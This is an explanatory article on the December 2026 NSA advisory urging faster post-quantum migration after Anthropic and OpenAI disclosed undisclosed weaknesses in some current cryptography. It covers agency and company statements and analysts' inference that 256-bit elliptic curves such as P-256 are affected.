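# What is publicly known about the AI findings behind the December 2026 NSA encryption advisory

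## The encryption methods at issue

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published an advisory telling operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signature methods that should withstand quantum computers. In the accompanying press release, the NSA (2026) said one reason was that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement the same day, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". As of 6 December neither the agencies nor the companies had said what the discoveries were or which methods they affected.

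The advisory addresses National Security Systems, which the NSA (2022) describes as networks that contain classified information or are otherwise critical to military and intelligence work. But those networks use much the same public encryption methods as everyone else. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds*, a news report for The Record, that the methods the NSA told operators to look for include some widely used to secure websites.

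### Agreeing keys and signing

Public-key cryptography gives each party two linked keys, a public one to share and a private one to keep secret. It is secure only as long as nobody can derive the private key from the public one with a feasible amount of computation. Nobody has proved that this is impossible for any widely used method. Hurst (2026), who has carried out cryptographic migrations, explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that for many schemes, researchers can prove that an efficient attack would also efficiently solve a particular mathematical problem, but how hard that problem is remains an open question. New mathematics can therefore weaken even a perfectly implemented method.

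Public-key methods do two jobs, one of which is to let computers agree on a key. Two computers that have never communicated before exchange public values over an unprotected connection. Each combines the value it receives with its own secret, and both arrive at the same key. They then use that key to encrypt their traffic with a faster cipher, usually AES. An eavesdropper who recorded everything they sent and later learns to recover either secret can rebuild the key and read the traffic.

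This failure can also expose traffic recorded earlier, which is why officials worry about attacks that do not exist yet. In the 2023 press release *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the NSA and its partners warned that hackers could target sensitive information now and use a future quantum computer to read it. By 2 December 2026, the NSA was stating as fact that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" for this purpose, though it gave no examples. As Hurst points out, you can upgrade both ends of a connection next year, but whoever recorded today's traffic will still have it.

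The other job is signing. The holder of a private key attaches a signature to a message or file, and anyone with the public key can check it. Browsers use signatures to confirm that they have reached the real site, and devices use them to confirm that an update came from the manufacturer. Hurst writes that an attacker who can forge signatures can impersonate a server or sign a software update. Forgery does not expose old traffic, and it works only while somebody still trusts the weak key, so replacing the key in time prevents the damage.

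Replacing signature keys is slow because they form a chain of trust. A root authority vouches for intermediate authorities, which vouch for individual websites through certificates. In *What do we do with keys?* (2026), Garrett, a security developer who stresses that he is no cryptographer, explains that the damage from a broken key depends on the key's place in the chain. Someone who breaks an intermediate authority's key can issue certificates for any domain, while someone who breaks a single site's key can only impersonate that site. Adding a strong new root does not help while clients still accept the old one, because a forger can keep using the old one against them. The problem is worse for firmware, the low-level software in a device. In its *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024), the NSA warned that the method a device uses to check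 its firmware is often locked in for the life of the system.

### RSA, elliptic curves and lattices

RSA, the oldest of the methods at issue, relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. Its keys are long, commonly 2048 or 3072 bits. It is now used mostly for signatures and certificates, including many of the web's root and intermediate certificates.

Elliptic-curve methods rely on a different problem. A computer can quickly "multiply" a fixed point on a curve by a secret number, but recovering the number from the resulting point is hard. The keys are much shorter than RSA keys and signing is much faster, which is why much of the internet adopted curves. Two 256-bit designs dominate. P-256 is a US government standard, common in web certificates and in the security chips that hold a device's identity. Curve25519 is called X25519 when used for key agreement and Ed25519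 when used for signatures, and many administrators use Ed25519 to log in to servers over SSH. Connections without post-quantum protection mostly rely on P-256 and X25519, according to *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), a cryptography engineer's same-day reading of the official documents. Bitcoin uses another 256-bit curve, secp256k1. The NSA still accepts P-384, a larger relative of P-256, as an interim choice.

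Lattice methods are the newest. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the hard problems include finding unusually short steps between its points. Two US standards use lattices: ML-KEM for agreeing keys and ML-DSA for signatures. They are the replacements the NSA wants. ML-KEM already protects a good deal of web traffic, usually alongside X25519, but Valsorda describes ML-DSA as nowhere near as available. The rules for using ML-DSA in certificates on National Security Systems were still an internet draft in July 2026, when Jenkins (2026) published a version titled *CNSA2 Cert and CRL Profile*.

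Running ML-KEM alongside X25519 is an example of hybrid key exchange, in which both methods contribute to the final key. An attacker has to break both to read the traffic, so a flaw in only elliptic curves or only lattices would not expose a hybrid connection.

### Classical and quantum attacks

Until this month, the official reason for replacing RSA and elliptic curves was the threat from quantum computers. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could solve both the factoring problem and the elliptic-curve problem efficiently. No such machine is publicly known to exist. The NSA said in its 2024 FAQ that it did not know when one would exist, and that expert assessments "disagree significantly about timing".

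A classical attack runs on ordinary computers, so a good one could be used as soon as the computation it requires is feasible, without waiting for new hardware. The two kinds of attack also call for different stopgaps. In the same FAQ, the NSA says flatly that larger RSA or elliptic-curve keys would not address the quantum threat. Larger keys may well help against a classical attack, because the computation required can rise steeply with key size. P-384 could in principle remain usable for years after a classical weakness was found in 256-bit curves, but it would not stay safe for long once a quantum computer could break P-256.

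The replacements have to resist both classical and quantum attacks. "Post-quantum" means that a method is designed to resist quantum computers and is currently believed to do so. The NSA's *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite and Quantum Computing FAQ*, from January 2016, says that methods claimed to be classically secure often turn out not to be, and that the same can happen to methods labeled quantum-resistant. Quantum techniques are much less effective against ciphers such as AES, for which a long enough key is generally thought sufficient.

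### Bits of security, and what "broken" means

Cryptographers measure the work needed for an attack in bits of security. Defeating a method with *n* bits of security takes about 2ⁿ basic steps, so each extra bit doubles the work. Bits of security can differ from key length: a 256-bit curve gives only about 128 bits of security, because the best publicly known general attack takes roughly √N steps, where N is the number of possible keys, and the square root of 2²⁵⁶ is 2¹²⁸. By the same rule, P-384 gives about 192 bits.

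RSA needs far longer keys than P-256 for the same strength. Garrett takes his comparison from tables by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, which put both P-256 and RSA-3072 at 128 bits, generally considered the minimum for current use. An archived NSA page, *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite*, equates RSA-2048 with 112 bits. On those estimates, P-256 is 16 bits stronger than RSA-2048, so attacking it should take about 65,000 times as much computation.

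As a hypothetical example, a method that reduced the security of a 256-bit curve from 128 bits to 108 would cut the number of steps in an attack by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. A machine carrying out a billion billion steps every second would then need about ten million years instead of eleven trillion. That would be an enormous advance in mathematics, but it would not make anyone's messages readable in practice. If the loss were 64 bits, the same machine would finish in under twenty seconds. No agency or company has published a figure for the real loss, if there is one. Hurst notes that the agencies have not said which algorithms are affected, how much margin they have lost, or what an attack would cost.

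The word "broken" covers this whole range. Cryptographers call a method broken once an attack beats its intended strength, as with the 108-bit curve, whereas in ordinary speech the word means that someone can get in. Much of the confusion in the first days came from mixing the two meanings. Tangermann (2026) used the everyday sense in the headline of a Futurism article of 3 December, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, but acknowledged in the text that no AI company had publicly announced a breakthrough against the encryption in current use. Otto (2026) was more exact in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, a CyberScoop report from the day of the advisory, writing that officials "did not say that current encryption has been broken". Valsorda inferred the same day that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", which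 could mean anything from a theoretical loss to a usable attack.

How much a usable attack matters depends on its price. Garrett's example is the TPM, a chip that guards a device's private keys. Many older ones support only RSA-2048 and P-256. He guesses that physically extracting a key from such a chip costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 cost more than that, it would be cheaper for a thief to attack the chip, and a weak key in hardware would still be safer than a strong key on a disk. But he has no idea what breaking P-256 costs, so he cannot tell whether to switch.

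### The NSA's approved lists

The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite, or CNSA, is the NSA's list of public cryptographic methods that National Security Systems may use. It has two versions, and much of the argument over the advisory is about what they already contained.

| Purpose | CNSA 1.0 (2015) | CNSA 2.0 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing keys | P-384; RSA or Diffie-Hellman of at least 3072 bits | ML-KEM-1024 |
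| Signing | P-384; RSA of at least 3072 bits | ML-DSA-87; also LMS or XMSS for software and firmware |
| Encrypting data | AES-256 | AES-256 |
| Hashing (fingerprinting data) | SHA-384 | SHA-384 or SHA-512 |

Diffie-Hellman is an older method of agreeing on keys that uses large whole numbers. LMS and XMSS are signature methods based on hash functions, not lattices. The numbers after ML-KEM and ML-DSA indicate the largest and strongest version of each standard. All the public-key entries differ between the two lists, while the other entries are nearly the same.

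CNSA 1.0 replaced an earlier list, Suite B, which had allowed P-256 for information up to the SECRET level and required P-384 above that. An August 2015 advisory memorandum abolished the lower tier. The NSA wrote in its 2016 FAQ that National Security Systems "should no longer use" P-256, or RSA and Diffie-Hellman with 2048-bit keys. Its stated reason was that new equipment should meet a higher standard. Curve25519 was never on the NSA's list. P-256 has been off it for eleven years, so its absence in December 2026 is not in itself news.

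The 2015 rules made one exception, which let large certificate systems stay on RSA-2048, partly because budgets might not cover two upgrades. The NSA was therefore already tolerating RSA-2048 in places where it no longer allowed P-256, even though P-256 is the stronger of the two by the published estimates. Even P-521, a larger curve than P-384, needed special approval, because the NSA wanted everyone to use the same curve so that their systems would work together. So a method's absence from the list has never been a reliable sign that the NSA thought it was weak.

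CNSA 2.0, which the NSA announced in September 2022, takes effect in stages. According to the NSA's 2024 account, all new acquisitions for National Security Systems must comply from 1 January 2027 "unless otherwise noted". By the end of 2030, owners must phase out equipment that cannot support the new methods, which become mandatory at the end of 2031. The goal is for every such system to be quantum-resistant by 2035. Stern (2026) repeated the 2027, 2030 and 2031 dates in NSA slides in March 2026, nine months before the advisory.

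Product approval rules allow more time than the January date suggests. Commercial products for these systems normally have to pass an evaluation by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a US government programme. According to *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, a summary of NIAP's latest policy letter by the testing laboratory atsec, NIAP will accept products that meet only CNSA 1.0 throughout 2027 and require CNSA 2.0 for new evaluations from 1 January 2028. Buyers in early 2027 may therefore be subject to a rule requiring post-quantum methods when not all approved products have them.

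Civilian agencies follow a separate timetable. An executive order of 22 June 2026 moved the main federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and digital signatures on the most important systems are due a year later. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the White House budget office's instructions for carrying out the order, explicitly excludes National Security Systems.

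## What the agencies and companies have said

### The June order and its deadlines

The December documents build on Executive Order 14412, "Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks", which President Trump signed on 22 June 2026. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), the White House said the order was needed to keep data secure "as quantum technology evolves". The order puts the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the National Cyber Director in charge of the migration and requires agencies to name someone to lead their part. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, has until 31 December 2027 to complete a pilot project. OMB sent agencies its instructions on 24 June.

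Press accounts disagree about the deadlines. Otto reported that the order moved the mandatory federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin reported that agencies still have until 2035 to finish, and that only high-value assets and high-impact systems face earlier deadlines, 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures. The White House fact sheet supports Matishak and Martin. It applies the 2030 and 2031 dates to "high value assets for certain uses", and "high value assets" is the government's term for its most critical systems, which do not include ordinary federal office networks.

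National Security Systems have their own schedule. *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a law firm's guide published on Wiley Connect, traces their 2035 goal to a presidential memorandum and the January 2027 purchasing rule to an interagency committee's policy. The guide also says that certain systems validated under government-approved product profiles had to migrate to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2025, about a year before the advisory.

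On 1 October 2026 the NSA announced further post-quantum measures for National Security Systems under the June order, citing "emerging threats posed by quantum computing". Its December advisory added the AI findings as a second reason.

### The announcements of 2 December

Most of what the NSA has disclosed about that second reason is in two sentences of its press release, which Tsai (2026) reproduced the next day in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The NSA wrote that "frontier SI companies" had told the government of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It described this as a threat "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing" and said that together they pose a significant threat to the systems that protect sensitive information.

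The wording implies that more than one company reported more than one discovery, although it would also fit two companies reporting the same weakness. The discoveries affect only some of the methods in use. The word "alongside" separates the new threat from the old worry about quantum computers, which suggests a classical attack. It does not prove one, since a better algorithm for a future quantum computer would also be a new concern.

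"SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. ONCD, NSA, and CISA spelled it out in their joint statement and applied it to "frontier" models, meaning the most capable of the current generation. NIST used the same abbreviation a day later, and the NSA has a Super Intelligence Security Center. Readers therefore can't infer from the term how advanced the models behind the discoveries were.

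The NSA addressed the advisory to the owners and operators of National Security Systems (NSS) and their vendors, but it seems to have had other readers in mind too. Valsorda points to a footnote where the NSA describes CNSA 2.0 as its guidance "specific for NSS", while the rest of the text uses the broader term post-quantum cryptography. The agency also wrote in the press release that critical infrastructure and "nearly every other facet of modern technology" depend on cryptography.

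The advisory is a list of tasks, several of which Otto describes. Operators are to start by listing the public-key algorithms in their systems. The instruction, as Garrett quotes it, is to record what each system uses "for key establishment, signatures, and certificates" and to check particularly for methods on neither CNSA list. Most of the argument about which algorithm is affected stems from the examples the NSA gives with this instruction.

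Next, operators should modernize their public key infrastructure, the chain of certificates and authorities where old root certificates remain. They should also decide which equipment that cannot be patched to replace first. Finally, they should move services that use TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, to version 1.3 with approved settings. TLS supports post-quantum key exchange only in that version.

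Matishak and Martin report that the NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot make the change yet. The agency is stricter about new purchases, warning that leaving out quantum-resistant protection could create lasting vulnerabilities and force costly hardware replacement later. Otto reports that the NSA stressed the ability to replace an algorithm as much as the algorithm's strength.

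Matishak and Martin note that the NSA never describes the methods it wants operators to find and remove as broken or weakened, and that none of them was approved for National Security Systems anyway. Operators can learn from the advisory what to replace, but not which replacements matter most.

ONCD, NSA, and CISA wrote their joint statement for a wider public. They open with American technological leadership, then say that the latest models have solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics and that this ability has "real implications" for the systems that secure communications. They confirm that American companies disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They assess that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

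The agencies deny only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. Their statement could still be true if an attack were possible now but so expensive that a government could use it against only a handful of targets, or if an attack would become cheap enough for widespread use in five years. The agencies also call the statement their "current assessment", made "in consultation with these technology companies", so it relies at least partly on the judgment of the people who reported the problem. The agencies do not explain how they tested that judgment.

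The sentence is also consistent with the NSA's description, on the same day, of a "significant threat", since a danger can be serious and still some way off. But people who saw only one of the two documents could reasonably have come away alarmed or relieved, depending on which one they read. Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that a warning like this from the NSA was "quite rare", in the Newsweek report *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

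In the rest of the joint statement, the agencies describe bringing together AI developers, cloud providers, chip makers and the companies that run critical infrastructure, and they remind those companies that they are responsible for providing secure services. They say the administration has "further accelerated" the work begun under the June order.

Paoletto reports that late that night Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle said they strongly supported the government's effort to speed up the move to post-quantum standards and wanted it to happen as soon as possible. Eddy (2026) counted nine companies in *Tech giants urge encryption upgrades after NSA warning*, but the MacRumors report that Tsai quotes lists the same eight as Paoletto.

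The eight signatories include cloud providers, a phone maker and the two AI companies that turned out to have made the discoveries. Their signatures are good evidence that large technology companies took the warning seriously, but weaker evidence of what each company knew, since a company could support faster migration because of the quantum threat alone. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote separately that his company had received a briefing.

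### The British statements

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public-facing cybersecurity arm of British intelligence, spoke about two different but easily confused matters within about a day.

The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, commented first, in a statement about the lattice papers that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reported the statement around midday in London on 2 December, hours before the advisory. Whitehouse advised organizations to keep to the NCSC's existing timetable, which calls for moving high-priority systems to post-quantum cryptography by 2031. Woollacott also mentions rumors that someone had broken RSA, so the advisory cannot have started them.

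Britain's NCSC then responded to the NSA under the heading "NCSC advises urgent action on migration to post-quantum cryptography". The NSA had told its audience to accelerate, but the NCSC called for urgent action "in line with NCSC timelines", which it did not change.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the warning strengthened the case for organizations with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated technical dependencies to migrate faster, Otto reports. They could begin at once by adopting the NCSC's recommended post-quantum settings for TLS and asking their cloud providers what they planned. For "most users and systems" he recommended better general security and "a measured approach" to the migration. That advice would fit an attack that takes a lot of resources or that very few people know about, but it is hard to reconcile with a belief that ordinary traffic was about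 to become readable.

On 3 December UK officials went further than the Americans had. The Register, in a passage that Tsai quotes, reported that they had confirmed a previously undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography now in use, and that they saw "no immediate threat". It attributed the confirmation to the chief technology officer of the British agency, a post Whitehouse holds. Whitehouse had already commented on the lattice papers, which were public, so the undisclosed discovery had to be something else. This was the first official sign from outside the United States that the NSA was referring to unpublished work on other algorithms, which Whitehouse did not name.

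Since then, the agency's practical advice has been to prepare for surprises in general. The NCSC's December blog post *Cryptographic agility* warns that cryptography "is developing more quickly than we are used to" and recommends agility, the ability to swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding the system around it. This advice applies whichever algorithm turns out to be weak, so it doesn't indicate which one it is.

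### NIST's statement

NIST wrote the civilian standards, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and many organizations outside government follow its guidance. It published nothing on 2 December. Its only statement went up at 5:33 p.m. Washington time on 3 December, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that neither NIST's home page nor its news pages linked to the statement.

NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed "the recent research results reported by Anthropic" and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. Those results are presumably the lattice papers, which concern the mathematics behind the standards. The statement therefore addresses whether the replacements are sound. NIST names no algorithm, so the statement gives administrators little help in deciding whether to worry about RSA or elliptic-curve keys already in use.

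The statement recommends that organizations "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, beginning with high-risk and critical systems. It also recommends that NIST and the cryptography community urgently re-evaluate their projections, because AI is becoming such a capable analytic tool. NIST sets the dates on which US standards retire older methods, so a less optimistic projection would probably bring those dates forward. For companies that have budgeted for a slow migration, earlier dates could matter more than the advisory, which binds only National Security Systems.

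Soghoian, a writer on privacy and national security, wrote on 4 December that many cryptographers distrust the NSA, but that it had supplied more useful technical information than the body responsible for the civilian standards.

### Anthropic and OpenAI come forward

For three days, nobody said officially which companies had made the discoveries. On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves in a joint statement, which both published on their websites. The statement is the most informative document so far.

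Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that "in recent months", while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had "promptly" reported these to the US government, and that the government was referring to these discoveries on 2 December. This identifies at least two of the NSA's "frontier SI companies". The companies did not say whether both teams found the same weakness. It is also unclear how much of the work the models did, since the companies credit their researchers with the discovery and mention the models only as what was being tested.

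The companies said the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", which rules out a bug in one company's software that a patch could fix. They added that NIST's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses, and that the findings are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave a similar reassurance, writing that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public", but they left out the agencies' word "widespread". Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this to suggest that the companies' technology is not close to completely breaking any form of modern cryptography. The statement does not go that far. The public might be safe for now because an attack would cost too much, or because the few people who know how to carry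 one out are keeping it to themselves. There is some reason to take the second possibility seriously, because the companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and are adding safeguards to stop those models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The two companies' plans for their own systems may be more telling. Both are bringing their migration forward "from several years out to the first half of 2027", with critical systems finishing sooner. That is years ahead of the federal dates for high value assets and the British date for high-priority systems. Google's internal target, according to Otto, is 2029. The two companies know the details and evidently do not think they have until 2030, although they may also be moving early to set an example or because AI developers are unusually attractive targets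 for foreign intelligence services.

Anthropic and OpenAI also defended the research itself. They wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, partly because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They argued that stopping the work would not keep others from making the same discoveries, because American laboratories "are not the only research labs".

### What is stated and what is not

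Otto asked the NSA for further comment on 2 December, and his report includes no reply. Anthropic and OpenAI have refused in writing to publish their methods or the exact timing of their discoveries. Johnson reported that, as of 6 December, neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards or explained whether the findings break them completely or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

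| Question | Stated | Unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Who found it? | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models (Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December) | Whether both found the same weakness, and how much the models contributed |
| Which algorithm? | Some cryptography now in use (ONCD, NSA, and CISA, 2 December), but not NIST's post-quantum standards (Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December) | The name of any affected algorithm or key size |
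| Classical or quantum? | A threat "alongside" existing quantum concerns (NSA press release, 2 December, in Tsai) | Whether an attack needs a quantum computer |
| Cost of attack? | No "immediate and widespread threat" (ONCD, NSA, and CISA, 2 December) | The security lost, the computation required, and whether anyone has tried it on a real key |
| Date of disclosure? | Found "in recent months" and reported "promptly" (Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December) | The dates on which each company made its discovery and told the government |

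## The view that the advisory points to 256-bit elliptic curves

No official had named an affected algorithm, so on 2 December cryptographers began trying to infer one from the advisory's wording. Filippo Valsorda, founder of the open-source company Geomys, wrote the interpretation that caught on. Two days later, in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, Adam Shostack (2026) called the NSA's guidance "not very clear" and listed Valsorda's "widely cited" post among the useful interpretations.

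Valsorda concluded that P-256 and the Curve25519 family have probably lost much of their strength, and perhaps all of it. He thought RSA and P-384 might be fine for now, and he italicized "might". He saw no new problem with ML-KEM or ML-DSA and wanted everyone to adopt them far sooner than planned.

All of this is inference from published documents. Valsorda cites no briefing and no inside source, and he apologizes for a "hastily drafted" post.

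### The inventory item

Valsorda calls one instruction in the advisory "the most telling bit". This is the inventory item, the line about checking for algorithms on neither CNSA list. In brackets, after "e.g.", the NSA gives five examples:

- "DSA", an old signature method that works with large whole numbers and not with curves.
- "elliptic curves other than P-384 or P-521 for ECDH or ECDSA". ECDH is the usual way to agree a key using a curve, and ECDSA is the usual way to sign with one.
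- "EdDSA", a newer way of signing with curves. Ed25519 is the best-known version.
- "deprecated Diffie-Hellman groups", meaning sets of numbers for Diffie-Hellman that standards bodies have retired.
- "pairing-based cryptography", which relies on a special way of combining points on certain curves. Some blockchains and anonymous-credential systems use it.

Valsorda infers that the NSA is referring to P-256, which it does not name here, because P-256 is by far the most common curve left after excluding P-384 and P-521. He infers Ed25519 from "EdDSA" and includes X25519 because it uses the same underlying curve. He takes pairings as a further hint, since most pairing-based systems work in a group whose size is a number of about 256 bits. He warns that the name of one popular curve, BLS12-381, is misleading, because its group size is a 255-bit number.

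The other two examples, DSA and the old Diffie-Hellman groups, aren't elliptic-curve methods. Valsorda sets them aside, saying that nobody should still be using them and that they have all but disappeared from web connections and SSH. He treats only the other three as news, although the NSA lists all five together without distinguishing between them.

The three he keeps also cover more than 256-bit curves. Valsorda writes that Ed25519 is the only form of EdDSA in NIST's specifications, but NIST's current signature standard also includes Ed448, whose curve is larger than P-384. The phrase "elliptic curves other than P-384 or P-521" also covers the 512-bit curve of the European Brainpool family. If the NSA were worried only about small curves, it would have had no reason to flag these larger ones. The exception for P-521 supports his view a little. CNSA 1.0 names only P-384, so the NSA may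 have exempted P-521 because of its size.

Valsorda gives as much weight to the absence of RSA from the examples: "They are *not* calling out RSA." CNSA 1.0 requires RSA keys of at least 3072 bits, so the NSA could have listed shorter RSA keys as naturally as it listed smaller curves.

### What the NSA still accepts

The NSA does mention RSA later in the advisory, where it tells operators who are updating certificate systems to check that they use 3072-bit RSA, or P-384, "as the base size for roots". In a footnote, it adds that 2048-bit RSA ("2K") "may be required for legacy support in certain instances". Andy Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, quotes a similar instruction to turn on post-quantum options where they exist and "otherwise configure to the strongest approved classical options". For those classical options, the NSA refers operators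 to the CNSA 1.0 algorithms in an appendix.

On this basis, Valsorda recommends ML-DSA for certificates where possible, then RSA-3072 or P-384, and RSA-2048 only if those are impossible too. He leaves out P-256, though it is stronger than RSA-2048 by the published estimates. He sums up the document as a "get off 256-bit elliptic curves" advisory.

The table compares his conclusions with the NSA's two approved lists and with the inventory item.

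| Method | On an approved list? | Flagged in the inventory item? | What Valsorda concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | Neither | Yes, by elimination | Likely broken or much weaker than believed |
| Ed25519 | Neither | Yes, as EdDSA | The same as P-256 |
| P-384 | CNSA 1.0 | No; the NSA accepts it for roots | Might be fine as a stopgap |
| RSA-2048 | Neither | No; the NSA tolerates it for some legacy uses | A last resort |
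| RSA-3072 | CNSA 1.0 | No; the NSA accepts it for roots | Might be fine as a stopgap |
| Finite-field DSA | Neither | Yes | Obsolete already |
| Pairings | Neither | Yes | Another hint about 256-bit curves |
| ML-KEM | CNSA 2.0, in its largest version | No; the NSA wants operators to adopt it | Doing fine; adopt it as soon as possible |

In seven of the eight rows, the NSA flags a method exactly when neither its 2015 list nor its 2022 list approves it, so someone could have filled in those rows without knowing about the AI discoveries. Hurst, who says he trusts Valsorda's judgment, was less confident about the inference for much the same reason. The exception is RSA-2048, which is on neither list, but the NSA leaves it out of the examples and allows for it in a footnote.

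Garrett also found this odd, and on 4 December he offered two explanations. The first is that the NSA makes exceptions only where software already in use needs them. Some of that software may support nothing better than RSA-2048, while the agency may know of none that supports P-256 but not P-384. The second is that P-256 is now weaker than RSA-2048, by an unknown amount. Garrett leans toward the second explanation, partly because of what browser makers did after the advisory.

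It is hard to tell from the advisory alone whether this view is right. The NSA introduced its examples with "e.g.", so the list may be incomplete, and the agency had already made an exception for RSA-2048 in large certificate systems in 2015. Still, if the NSA had just learned of a weakness in P-256 and none in RSA, it would probably have written a very similar advisory.

The case against Curve25519 is weaker than the case against P-256, since the NSA had never approved Curve25519. Garrett suspects Ed25519 only on the assumption that P-256 is weak and that the weakness affects elliptic curves in general, not just the ones NIST standardized. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026), a timeline of the week's events, notes on 4 December that P-256 was the only curve people had named consistently.

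If Garrett's assumption is right, bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, would also be at risk. *Prince* (Constantin, 2026), a 3 December report for The Next Web, covered Valsorda's reading together with a two-year low in bitcoin's price.

### Hybrids and the CNSA 2.0 footnote

Valsorda also noticed a change in the NSA's tone on hybrid key exchange, which the agency had previously discouraged. The NSA tells anyone "needing a hybrid key exchange" in the advisory to follow RFC 10024, a specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. According to Wang, the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ had said they would buy only products that could use post-quantum methods alone, arguing that hybrids were complicated to implement and less efficient.

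Valsorda thinks the change means the NSA is in a great hurry. He reads the sentence as permission to use X25519 combined with ML-KEM-768, because that is the most widely available post-quantum option, even though CNSA 2.0 requires the larger ML-KEM-1024. He approves of the decision and thinks it makes it more believable that the NSA opposed hybrids for the sake of simplicity, as it had said.

The NSA doesn't name that combination in the sentence he quotes, and "if needing" is hardly an endorsement. Using the combination to move away from weak curves could make sense even if X25519 is one of them, as Valsorda believes, because an attacker who could break X25519 would still have to break ML-KEM. The permission is therefore decent evidence that the NSA is in a hurry and trusts ML-KEM, but weak evidence about curves, because an agency worried only about quantum computers could also have relaxed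 its rule to move faster.

He also cites the footnote in which the NSA calls CNSA 2.0 specific to National Security Systems as evidence that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are sound. If someone had weakened the lattice methods, he would expect the NSA to urge everyone to use the largest versions.

This is less persuasive given the press release, in which the NSA tells the owners of those systems that they "must prioritize implementation" of CNSA 2.0 and should require it in their purchases. The footnote may only separate the rules for these owners from the advice for everyone else. Valsorda's conclusion has still held up, since Anthropic and OpenAI backed it on 5 December.

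### Why he infers a classical attack

Valsorda infers that the AI companies found a classical attack. He reasons that a better quantum algorithm would be a "significant threat" only alongside big progress toward a computer able to run it, and the NSA mentions no such progress.

This argument has a gap, because the NSA used that phrase for the new discoveries and the existing quantum concerns taken together. An algorithm that could run on a much smaller quantum computer would bring the danger closer without any news about hardware, and the NSA might well describe that in the same words.

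The stopgaps support his conclusion better, because moving from P-256 to P-384 would be mostly wasted effort if the new attack needed a quantum computer. But this argument holds only if the NSA had the discoveries in mind when it named P-384 and RSA-3072, and both were already its approved conventional choices.

If the attack is classical, Valsorda warns that connections without post-quantum protection might be "retroactively compromised much sooner than anticipated". He also writes that post-quantum authentication "went from a later thing to a now thing". Signatures would become urgent because a forger would no longer have to wait for a quantum computer.

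Valsorda's view can be reconciled with the joint statement, in which the agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the statement isn't evidence for his view. He notes that the statement is a separate document, which he thinks the agencies wrote for the general public and not for engineers, and he agrees with them that nobody needs to panic. He also suggests that the attack might be "barely practical", which would make the threat immediate but not widespread until somebody improved the method.

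His own plans suggest that he takes the danger seriously. Where he has the authority, he is discussing replacing key exchange that relies only on 256-bit curves with hybrids that include ML-KEM. For authentication, he is preparing to require ML-DSA, or else RSA-3072 or P-384, which he expects to be difficult. He is also making contingency plans in case attacks on elliptic curves or RSA appear or improve over the coming weeks and months. But he acknowledges that bugs that let an intruder run code on someone else's machine might still matter more.

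### Schneier, Menezes and Bellovin

In *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Bruce Schneier (2026), who has written about cryptography for decades, said on 3 December that the NSA's announcement had surprised him. Post-quantum methods are relatively new, and cryptographers have studied them far less than the methods they replace. If AI is getting good at finding weaknesses, the newer methods ought to be more vulnerable, so hurrying toward them looks like the wrong response unless the NSA knows that an older method is already vulnerable.

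To find out what, Schneier turned to the inventory item, which he said "implies a break to elliptic curve systems". He also quoted Valsorda's analysis of it at length. His puzzle is therefore a separate reason to think that an older method has a problem, but for the step from there to elliptic curves he relies on the same line of the advisory as Valsorda. (He later added a tip from an unnamed source, which is a different kind of evidence.)

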